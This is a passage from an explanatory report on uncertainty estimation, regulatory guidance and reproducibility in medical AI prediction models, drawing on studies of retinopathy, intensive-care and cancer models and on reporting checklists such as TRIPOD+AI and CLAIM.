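Bayesian methods begin with a range of plausible weights and use the training data to work out how plausible each set is. Running the model for one patient with many plausible sets of weights gives a distribution of predicted risks. This distribution reflects uncertainty from limited training data if the type of model and the starting assumptions are suitable. Exact calculations are impractical for networks with millions of weights, so developers use approximations.

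Riley and colleagues describe a Bayesian logistic regression that predicted which cancer patients would need acute care after starting chemotherapy. Its developers suggested gathering more information about patients whose interval for predicted risk included the threshold of 0.2. These intervals were wider for Black patients than for other groups, a difference that the average risk alone would not have shown.

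An ensemble's predictions also form a distribution, which reflects only chance in training unless the developers train the models on different samples of patients.

The average prediction across bootstrap models can differ from the original model's prediction. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The original model estimated his risk at 5.1%, but the average across bootstrap models was 4.7%, so accounting for uncertainty reversed the recommendation.

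Developers can also express an interval as an effective sample size, the number of identical patients whose outcomes would give an equally precise estimate. For the 54-year-old in the CRASH example, it is about 80. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model could abstain when the number is below ten. This rule is lenient, since it would allow a prediction for a heart-attack patient, described by Riley and colleagues, whose predicted risk of 0.24 has an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58, an effective sample size of roughly 11.

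### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible diagnoses instead of an interval around the risk. Developers choose how often the list may leave out the correct diagnosis, for example 10% of the time, and then:

1. Set aside n patients whom they did not use for training and whose diagnoses they know.
2. Score each patient as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so that a high score means a surprising case.
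3. Sort the scores and find the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 patients, q is the 90th-lowest score. If q is 0.7, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. For a patient with probabilities of 0.85 for a benign tumour and 0.15 for a malignant one, the list contains only "benign". If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it contains both diagnoses.

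The method works for any model, however bad, because it relies only on the order of the scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, that patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90, which means the list includes the correct diagnosis.

This coverage is an average over all patients. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients have a common form of a disease and the list includes the correct diagnosis for 93% of them, while 100 have a rare form and the list includes it for 63%. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%, which meets the target even though the list misses the diagnosis for more than a third of patients with the rare form. Developers can calculate a separate q for each group they can identify in advance, but this requires enough patients in each. With fewer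 than nine patients in a group, the method has to list every diagnosis to guarantee 90%. The guarantee also no longer holds if the model is used at a hospital with different patients.

A list of possible outcomes designed to include the true one 90% of the time does not show how reliable a predicted risk is. If a patient's risk of a complication is known to be exactly 30%, the list will usually include both "complication" and "no complication". A patient whose risk is hard to estimate may get the same list.

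*CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (2026) adds a related method, Venn–Abers prediction, which recalibrates the patient's risk twice, once assuming that the patient will not have the event (here, a change of medication) and once assuming that the patient will. The paper treats the gap between the two risks as a measure of how stable the decision is. However, the gap mainly reflects how many patients with similar predictions were available for recalibration. It does not include the effect of retraining the model, which Miller and Blume found can reverse a decision.

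| Method | Uncertainty it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | Limited training data | A wrong type of model, unfamiliar patients |
| Ensemble with new seeds | Chance in training | Sampling of patients, errors that all the models share |
| Ensemble on bootstrap samples | Sampling of patients, and chance in training if the seeds also change | Developers' other choices, unfamiliar patients |
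| Conformal prediction | How often a list contains the right diagnosis, on average | Poor coverage in subgroups, how reliable the risk is |

Checking an interval around a patient's risk is harder than checking a list of diagnoses. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) explains that doctors see whether a patient has a stroke but never see the patient's true risk. Outside simulations, researchers generally cannot check directly how often such intervals contain that risk.

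### Whether to show doctors the interval

Researchers disagree about whether doctors should see these intervals. Riley and colleagues want every model to provide them, partly so that reviewers and hospitals can recognise models built on too little data, and doctors can see when a risk estimate is too uncertain to rely on. The patients Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. One person recalled a consultant's estimate of a 70% chance of survival from Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, and thought knowing its uncertainty might have led to different treatment.

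Riley and colleagues also cite opponents, who argue that a risk already expresses uncertainty and that an interval around it is often an unnecessary complication. Decision theory partly supports them. If a patient's treatment threshold is 5% and the average of the plausible risks is 4.7%, not treating has the higher expected benefit whether the interval is narrow or wide. The width matters when the doctor could order another test, or wait, before deciding. In Riley and colleagues' example, a predicted prostate cancer risk of 0.5% has an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with other serious illnesses might ignore the upper end, while a healthy 40-year-old might ask for more tests.

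An interval can also be falsely reassuring. In Barreñada and colleagues' experiment, an interval based only on sampling would have been about 0.04 wide with 10,000 training patients, although other reasonable choices could have moved the risk much further. They recommend that doctors discuss the uncertainty with patients and treat the model as one source of information. But they don't think uncertain individual risks are a reason to reject a model, because a strategy can benefit patients as a group even when another equally useful model would treat some of them differently.

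There is little evidence here on how doctors respond to intervals. Riley and colleagues cite a 2007 review by Politi and others, which concluded that reactions to uncertainty depend on the person and on how the uncertainty is presented. The review covered the benefits and harms of treatments, not risks estimated by prediction models. International standards for patient decision aids advise caution when presenting uncertainty because it can be upsetting and hard to understand. Riley and colleagues accept that doctors should not always show patients the interval, and call for more research. A useful experiment would randomly assign doctors to see the same risks with or without intervals and compare their decisions.

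Few researchers study the problem. Marconi and Cabitza searched medical informatics journals and found that only 0.3% of machine learning articles dealt with measuring or managing uncertainty. This figure is rough, like their figure for external validation, because a paper can use Bayesian methods or confidence intervals without containing the phrases they searched for.

### What US regulators require

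The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, published draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers give confidence intervals for all performance estimates in a device's labelling and report performance for important subgroups, hospitals and types of equipment. It also recommends that they justify the sample size of their validation study. For devices that predict the course of a disease, the FDA says a calibration analysis may be needed.

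The FDA's guidance is not binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on October 2 that finalising it was one of the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months, so it was still a draft then. André and colleagues overstate the draft when they write that the FDA requires confidence intervals from companies that submit AI devices.

Some types of device face binding rules. For one type of software that helps to diagnose disease from images, US federal regulations (eCFR) require enough test cases from each important group to characterise the device's performance and confidence intervals in that group. The requirement is almost the same for certain software that measures structures in images, but the test data must also be independent of the training data. In June, the FDA (2026) published a final order on measurement software of this kind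 that uses machine learning and has a plan for future changes. These passages do not set a maximum width for the intervals.

Confidence intervals for sensitivity or the Dice score do not show how uncertain an individual prediction is. The draft guidance says that information about the uncertainty of a device's outputs is important, and suggests studies of repeatability and reproducibility. Such studies can show whether a device gives the same answer when a patient has a second scan, but they would not normally show how the answer would change if the manufacturer had trained the model on other patients.

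Generative AI, which produces text or images, may need different tests. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess devices that use it, both before and after they reach the market. Taylor lists draft guidance on generative AI among the agency's priorities for the coming year.

The public may see much less than the regulator. In the draft guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe their models in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one, but that description goes into the submission's software documentation. For users, the agency suggests a "model card", a short summary of the device's purpose, performance and limitations, and includes an example device summary that contains one. Model cards are optional, so a hospital comparing two devices may find confidence intervals and subgroup results for one but have to ask the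 manufacturer for the other's.

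## What papers disclose and whether their results can be rebuilt

A researcher who wants to check a published model usually has only the paper and whatever code and data came with it. The most direct check is to rebuild the model and compare the scores. Researchers have little incentive to try, because journals tend to reject replication studies for lack of novelty, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology's reproducibility problem is bigger than open access*, which covers talks at a 2026 radiology congress.

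### A network that detects diabetic eye disease

In 2016, researchers at Google reported that a network could detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, with an AUC of 0.99 on two test sets. They did not publish their code, and their training images were private. Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019), in *Reproduction study using public data*, rebuilt the network with 57,146 public images instead of the original 118,419. They used the same architecture and, like the original team, averaged the predictions of ten networks.

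The rebuilt network's AUC was 0.951 on images from EyePACS, the US screening programme that had supplied many of the original images, and 0.853 on Messidor-2, a public test set that both teams used. The 95% interval for the Messidor-2 figure was 0.835 to 0.871, so the choice of test images cannot explain the gap from the original result. At the high-specificity threshold, the rebuilt network detected 68.7% of the Messidor-2 images with disease, compared with 87.0% for the original.

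The 2016 paper did not give the hyperparameters. The original team later published many of them, but not how it had rescaled the brightness of the images. In an earlier version of the work, *Replication study* (2018), Voets and colleagues tried three common methods:

| Brightness rescaled to | AUC on EyePACS | AUC on Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| A range from −1 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| An average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
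| A range from 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Someone following the original paper could reasonably have chosen any of the three. On EyePACS, that one undisclosed choice changed the AUC by 0.08.

The data may explain more of the gap. Several eye doctors had graded each original image, while the public images had one grade each. The public Messidor-2 grades were also given per patient, based on the worse eye, so a photograph of a healthy eye could be labeled "diseased". The original team told Voets and colleagues that a network trained on images from a single source can depend too much on that source's cameras and patients, and that this had changed the AUC by as much as 10% in the team's own experiments. Because both the data and the settings differed, Voets and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed, and they did not rule out errors in either study.

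They do not think their result refutes the original finding. Other teams have built networks that detect diabetic retinopathy well, and the FDA approved one in 2018. So the broad claim that deep learning can detect the disease held up, even though nobody outside Google could confirm the 0.99.

### Patient groups that others could not select again

Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, examined 28 papers that predicted death among intensive-care patients. All of the papers used the public MIMIC database, so applying the same selection rules should have produced the same patients. Johnson and colleagues applied the published rules for 38 experiments. In half of them, the number of patients differed from the published number by at least 25%. In the worst case, the paper reported 10,202 patients and its rules gave 21,969.

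Many of the papers did not state how long a patient had to stay to be included, or whether a second admission counted. Some authors may have thought these rules too obvious to mention. Several studies of death within a year of leaving hospital had apparently excluded patients who died in hospital, without saying so. Johnson and colleagues found precise rules, such as "at least one heart rate measurement", much more useful than general ones, such as "excluded patients with missing data", because only the precise rules can be turned directly into code.

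A reconstructed dataset can be close in size to the original without containing the same patients. One of the closest matches in size was for a study that its lead researcher had described fully in a PhD thesis. The original had 10,066 patients and the reconstruction had 10,696. But the published death rate was 17.0% and the reconstructed one was 6.35%, so the two teams must have selected different patients or counted deaths differently.

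Johnson and colleagues then trained an untuned, standard decision-tree model on each reconstructed group. Its AUC was higher than the published one in 32 of the 38 experiments, by up to 0.19. This does not prove that the published models were poor, because a different group of patients can be easier to predict. Four of the experiments used a fixed set of 4,000 patients from a 2012 competition, and Johnson and colleagues matched its size exactly. In those four, the standard model's AUC ranged from 0.014 below the published figure to 0.028 above it. Most of the apparent improvement in the other experiments may therefore have come from the choice of patients.

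### Three models for head and neck cancer

Mateus, Volmer and colleagues (2023), in *Image based prognosis in head and neck cancer using convolutional neural networks*, tried to rebuild three networks that predict from a CT scan whether a tumour will spread to other organs. All three original teams had used public scans.

| Original team | Main obstacles | Published AUC | Rebuilt AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
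| Diamant and colleagues | No description of preprocessing, code that did not fully work, unclear software versions | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Preprocessing code available only on request | 0.75 in cross-validation, 0.81 at another hospital | 0.73 and 0.75 |
| Le and colleagues | Incomplete description of how to prepare the scans | 0.84 | Could not be rebuilt |

None of the three papers gave the random seed, so an exact match was impossible. Mateus and colleagues came close to the original scores when they rebuilt Lombardo's network, although they describe their result as identical. Both rebuilt scores were within the ranges that Lombardo's team had published. That team helped by answering a request for its preprocessing code. Diamant's team did not reply, and Le's said it was still preparing its code for release.

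Mateus and colleagues also scored each paper on CLAIM, a reporting checklist for medical imaging. Diamant's paper covered 74% of the items, Lombardo's 88% and Le's 86%. The paper they could not rebuild scored almost as well as the one they rebuilt most closely. The percentage weights every item equally, although a single missing step can prevent a rebuild.

Their own network shows how much preprocessing can matter. CT scanners record a wide range of tissue densities, and developers choose which part of that range the network receives. With three choices, the average test AUC varied from 0.78 to 0.85. These figures are imprecise, because only 8 of the 137 test patients had tumours that spread.

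### The dispute over Google's breast-screening model

In 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their system for reading mammograms could outperform radiologists in some settings. They did not release the training code, which they said depended heavily on internal tools and hardware. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) replied in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that withholding the code undermined the work's scientific value.

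Google's team had said that its written description was detailed enough for others to repeat the method. The system combined three networks, and the critics reported that the paper omitted the learning rate and length of training for two of them. It also omitted the optimiser for one of those two and the settings for data augmentation.

Haibe-Kains and colleagues wanted Google to publish the code even if it could not run elsewhere. They also wanted the trained model and perhaps some artificial examples. If the scans had to stay private, they wanted the model's predictions and the correct answers for each case, and a way for a few independent researchers to examine the data. They argued that concerns about patient privacy do not justify withholding code.

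In their published reply, McKinney and colleagues pointed out that any researcher could apply for access to their largest dataset, the British OPTIMAM database, and that another group had already published results using it. The American scans belonged to a hospital system, so Google had no right to share them. McKinney and colleagues supplied the missing settings in an addendum, but they still declined to release the code. They said that much of it built on software Google had already made public, and that the rest mostly moved data around Google's computers and had little scientific value.

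They said they kept the trained model private because regulators would probably classify it as a medical device, people might misuse it if Google released it without oversight, and its weights might reveal information about the patients in the training data. They also argued that medical technology has to remain commercially sustainable.

Google's case for withholding material is strongest for the American scans, since a company cannot give away records that belong to someone else. Its case for withholding the training code is weaker, because the objections about medical devices and leaking weights apply to the trained model, and the code contains neither weights nor scans. The retinopathy and head and neck studies also suggest that data-handling code can matter a great deal, since small undocumented choices in handling data changed the AUC. Google's reply did not specifically address the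 request for predictions and correct answers. Outsiders could have used these to recalculate the AUC, its confidence interval and the calibration, but not to look for leakage or shortcuts.

### What audits count as reproducible

Rebuilding one model can take months, so most researchers who study disclosure instead check whether the materials needed to rebuild it exist. Renard and colleagues read 23 papers on segmentation from 2014 to 2017. In *Reproducibility of the Methods in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning* (2022), Simkó, Garpebring and colleagues examined all 316 full papers from the first five years of the MIDL conference. Wu and colleagues used a computer to search about 2,600 papers on AI in healthcare. The review *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (2026) cites an audit of 257 radiomics studies in leading journals.

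| Audit | What counted as success | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Renard and colleagues | The text describes the handling of the data and the training settings | 9% |
| Simkó and colleagues | Public data, exact software versions and training code | 22% |
| Wu and colleagues | A public dataset and a link to code | 26% |
| Radiomics audit | Shared or public data, and shared code | 3% |

None of these percentages counts papers whose code was rerun and gave the published result. Simkó and colleagues list that check as their next step. The percentages also cannot be compared directly, because each audit used a different definition and examined a different kind of paper.

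Of the papers that Renard and colleagues read, 83% named the optimisation method, but 35% gave the batch size, which is the number of images the network processes before each update to its weights. Only 17% released their code.

At MIDL, the share of papers with a code repository rose from 30% in 2018 to 74% in 2022. The repositories themselves did not improve. Simkó and colleagues scored them out of five for software versions, training code, evaluation code, trained models and documentation, and the average was 3.3 in 2018 and 3.1 in 2022. Only 22% of the 2022 repositories included the trained model. Across all years, 13 were empty or had broken links, in some cases after the authors had promised to add the code on publication. Even so, the share of all papers that met the full definition rose from about 11% to 33%, simply because more authors shared something. (The text gives the total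 as 64 papers, but the percentages match 69.)

The finding from Wu and colleagues is better known as the 74% of papers that used private data or did not share code. The true figure may be higher. Papers from the medical database PubMed made up four-fifths of the sample, and fewer than 20% of them linked to code. For 26% of all papers to have both code and public data, about half of the conference papers would need to have code, and every paper with code would need to have a public dataset.

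Wu and colleagues also found that papers with both received 110% more citations on average than papers with neither. They present this as a reward for openness, but other differences, such as where the papers were published, may explain part of the gap.

Radiology researchers still rarely share their original data. According to AuntMinnieEurope, 12% of radiology articles share their primary data. The radiomics review cites a separate audit of AI studies in radiology and nuclear medicine, in which researchers had made only one of 161 private datasets available.

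### What the guidelines ask for

Reporting guidelines list what authors should disclose. TRIPOD+AI, published in April 2024, covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome and extends an earlier guideline written mainly for regression models. CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging, including how experts produced the reference answers. The MICCAI conference's checklist focuses more on implementation, including hyperparameters, computing equipment and the contents of the code repository.

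| Detail | TRIPOD+AI | CLAIM | MICCAI checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | No separate item | How the starting weights were set | Number of training runs |
| Data splits | How the data were divided for development and testing | The same, and whether the split was by patient or by image | Details of the training, tuning and test sets |
| Intervals | Confidence intervals for performance | Measures of uncertainty | Variation in the results and tests of significance |
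| Calibration | Named among the performance measures | No separate item | No separate item |
| Code | Whether and where the code is available | Software and versions | Software versions, training and evaluation code, trained models |

A paper can follow the reporting guidelines without giving others what they need to rebuild its model. Authors can satisfy the TRIPOD+AI item on code by stating that theirs is unavailable. Mateus and colleagues published their random seeds and a package that reruns their whole pipeline, and describe both as going beyond the checklists.

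Reviewers use PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, to judge whether a study is likely to be biased and whether its patients resemble the ones the reviewers are interested in. Its questions cover the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. For example, reviewers consider whether doctors would have had each predictor in time to use it, whether enough patients had the outcome, and whether the developers checked calibration as well as the AUC. A study could report every detail that TRIPOD+AI requires and still do badly on these questions.

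### Whether guidelines change practice

*Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) compared the abstracts of 214 orthopaedic studies from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI with 308 from the 18 months after. None of the four reporting items changed significantly. The share of abstracts that gave both the number of patients and the number of outcomes rose from 32.7% to 39.9%. The 95% interval for the change was about −1 to +16 percentage points, so a real improvement is possible. The share that mentioned a study registration rose from 0.5% to 1.0%, and confidence intervals became no more common.

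This is weak evidence that the guideline has failed. Many of the later studies must have been under way before it appeared, and a full paper can contain details that its abstract leaves out. Singh also scored all the abstracts alone. But the study does show that publishing a guideline had no large immediate effect in this field.

Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, read full papers and found that studies using machine learning reported 28.4% of the applicable TRIPOD+AI items on average, while studies using conventional statistics reported 38.1% of those in the older TRIPOD. The comparison is unfair to machine learning, because its studies were scored against a newer and more demanding list. About 94% of the papers dated from 2020 or 2021, years before that list existed. But both groups omitted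 basics that the older guideline already covered. None of the 53 studies fully explained how the sample size was chosen.

Scores also depend on how strictly reviewers apply a checklist. Partheniadis and colleagues counted an item only if every part of it was present. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 studies of cancer patients, found an average TRIPOD+AI score of 60%, ranging from 48% to 73%. Some of the difference between the two reviews' scores may come from the scoring method. Even in the review of cancer patients, only 25% of studies explained how they handled a rare outcome.

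More evidence supports compulsory rules. Wu and colleagues report that papers at conferences with a code-sharing mandate linked to code much more often, while the rate in PubMed journals hardly changed. Such conferences may also attract authors who would have shared their code anyway. Singh cites a before-and-after study of a surgical journal as evidence that compulsory checklists work better than voluntary ones.

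According to AuntMinnieEurope, 82% of imaging journals have a policy on sharing data, but almost none make sharing compulsory. MIDL's experience suggests that journals also need to check what authors submit. Its organisers added a field for a code link to the submission form, and the number of links rose, but nobody reviewed the repositories and their quality stayed the same. Simkó and colleagues propose that reviewers at least confirm that the link works and the repository is not empty, which would take a few minutes per paper. Rerunning the training would take far longer, so a journal might reserve it for models close to clinical use.

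### Containers, shared pipelines and hidden test sets

A container packages a program with the exact versions of all the software it needs. With a container from Diamant's team, Mateus and colleagues would not have had to guess which versions the team had used. They published a container for their own network, with data from a few example patients to run it on. A container does not remove the variation that comes from GPU arithmetic, and it is of limited use for retraining if the original scans are private.

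A shared program can select patients from hospital records and prepare their data. *MIMIC-Extract* (2019) provides one for the MIMIC database, because most research teams had been writing their own and not publishing it. Teams that use the same version with the same settings start from the same patients, which removes the problem Johnson and colleagues encountered. However, any mistake in the program affects everyone who uses it. Wu and colleagues warn that researchers often reuse older preprocessing code that nobody has carefully audited.

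Fixed training and test sets make comparisons fairer, as in the competition with 4,000 patients. Competition organisers often hide the test set so that teams cannot tune their methods on it. Some ask teams to submit software containers, which the organisers run themselves so that the patients' data never leave their computers. If organisers limit the number of submissions, the scores are trustworthy for that set of patients, but they do not show whether another team could train an equally good model from the paper.

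Wu and colleagues expect AI agents to take over some of the work of rebuilding published models. An agent could try dozens of preprocessing methods, whereas Voets and colleagues tried three. But if it keeps trying methods until the AUC matches the published one, it has tuned the model on the test set, and the match does not prove that the original team used the same method.

### Private data and the limits of anonymity

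Removing patients' names is often not enough to make scans safe to publish. At the 2026 congress, the radiologist Tobias Penzkofer gave examples, reported by AuntMinnieEurope. A team deleted the patient details stored alongside its chest CT scans but missed the name printed in the images. Software can reconstruct a recognisable face from an ordinary CT scan of the head. If a patient of unusual age was scanned on a rare machine in a known month, only a few people may fit that description.

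Penzkofer estimated that one patient's record, with its laboratory results, dates, diagnoses and scan details, contains 50 to 105 bits of identifying information. Each bit halves the number of people who could match, so 33 bits are enough to single out one person among about 8.6 billion (2³³). Someone would still need another source with the same details to name the patient, but a hospital cannot promise that a record this detailed will stay anonymous. Artificial records are safer, but Wu and colleagues note that they often leave out rare diseases and unusual combinations of treatments.

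Controlled access is a compromise in which researchers apply to use the data, agree to conditions and, in the strictest arrangements, analyse it on the host's computers without being able to copy it. OPTIMAM accepts applications for its mammograms, and the European project EUCAIM offers controlled access to cancer images after checking that they are anonymised. Luis Marti-Bonmati, a radiologist in Valencia, has proposed that the European Society of Radiology's journals require authors to deposit their data in EUCAIM. An independent team could then rerun a study without the scans being made public.

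Susanna Lee, who edits the journal *Radiology: Advances*, reported that preparing, storing and managing shared data uses about 6% of grant money at one US institution. She added that public funders usually require a plan for sharing data, while companies rarely do and almost always keep their data protected. Rules that apply only to publicly funded research would therefore not cover many of the models that reach hospitals.

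### Preregistration

Shared code and data show how researchers obtained a published result, but not how many other analyses they tried first. With preregistration, researchers record their plan before they see the results. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. A plan recorded in advance could expose the kind of selection that Varoquaux demonstrated by picking the best of many pipelines.

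Negative results are rare enough to suggest that many go unpublished. The radiomics review cites a sample of 149 articles in leading radiology journals, of which only one reported a negative result. AuntMinnieEurope reports that radiology has not widely adopted registered reports.

Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. A researcher who has used MIMIC for years already knows a lot about its patients, and nobody can verify that the researcher wrote the plan before looking at the data. Many decisions in deep learning also depend on how training goes. A realistic plan could let developers experiment on the training and tuning sets, but fix in advance the test patients, the main measure, the decision threshold and how many times the team may use the test set.

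### Complete reports of unsound studies

Some researchers object that better reporting does not make a study sound, and the work of Mateus and colleagues supports them. Their paper met 95% of the CLAIM items and came with code, seeds and a container, more than any of the three papers they examined. Anyone can now rerun their network, which predicts whether a tumour will return in or near its original site, but hospitals should not use it. Its AUC was 0.77 on the patients used to select it but 0.45, no better than chance, on patients from a Dutch hospital.

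However, Mateus and colleagues published the 0.45 themselves, so the 0.77 will not mislead readers. They also rebuilt the network from Diamant's team and tested it on the same Dutch patients, where its AUC for the same task was 0.44. Readers could not have learned this from the original paper, which reported no result from a separate test set.

Checklists can also give false reassurance. Wu and colleagues point out that authors may fill them in wrongly, and a tick beside "data splits" does not prove that the split was by patient. PROBAST+AI is designed to catch unsound methods, but reviewers can apply it only to what a paper reports. If the authors do not say how they divided the patients, the reviewer must answer "no information", whether or not the study had leakage.
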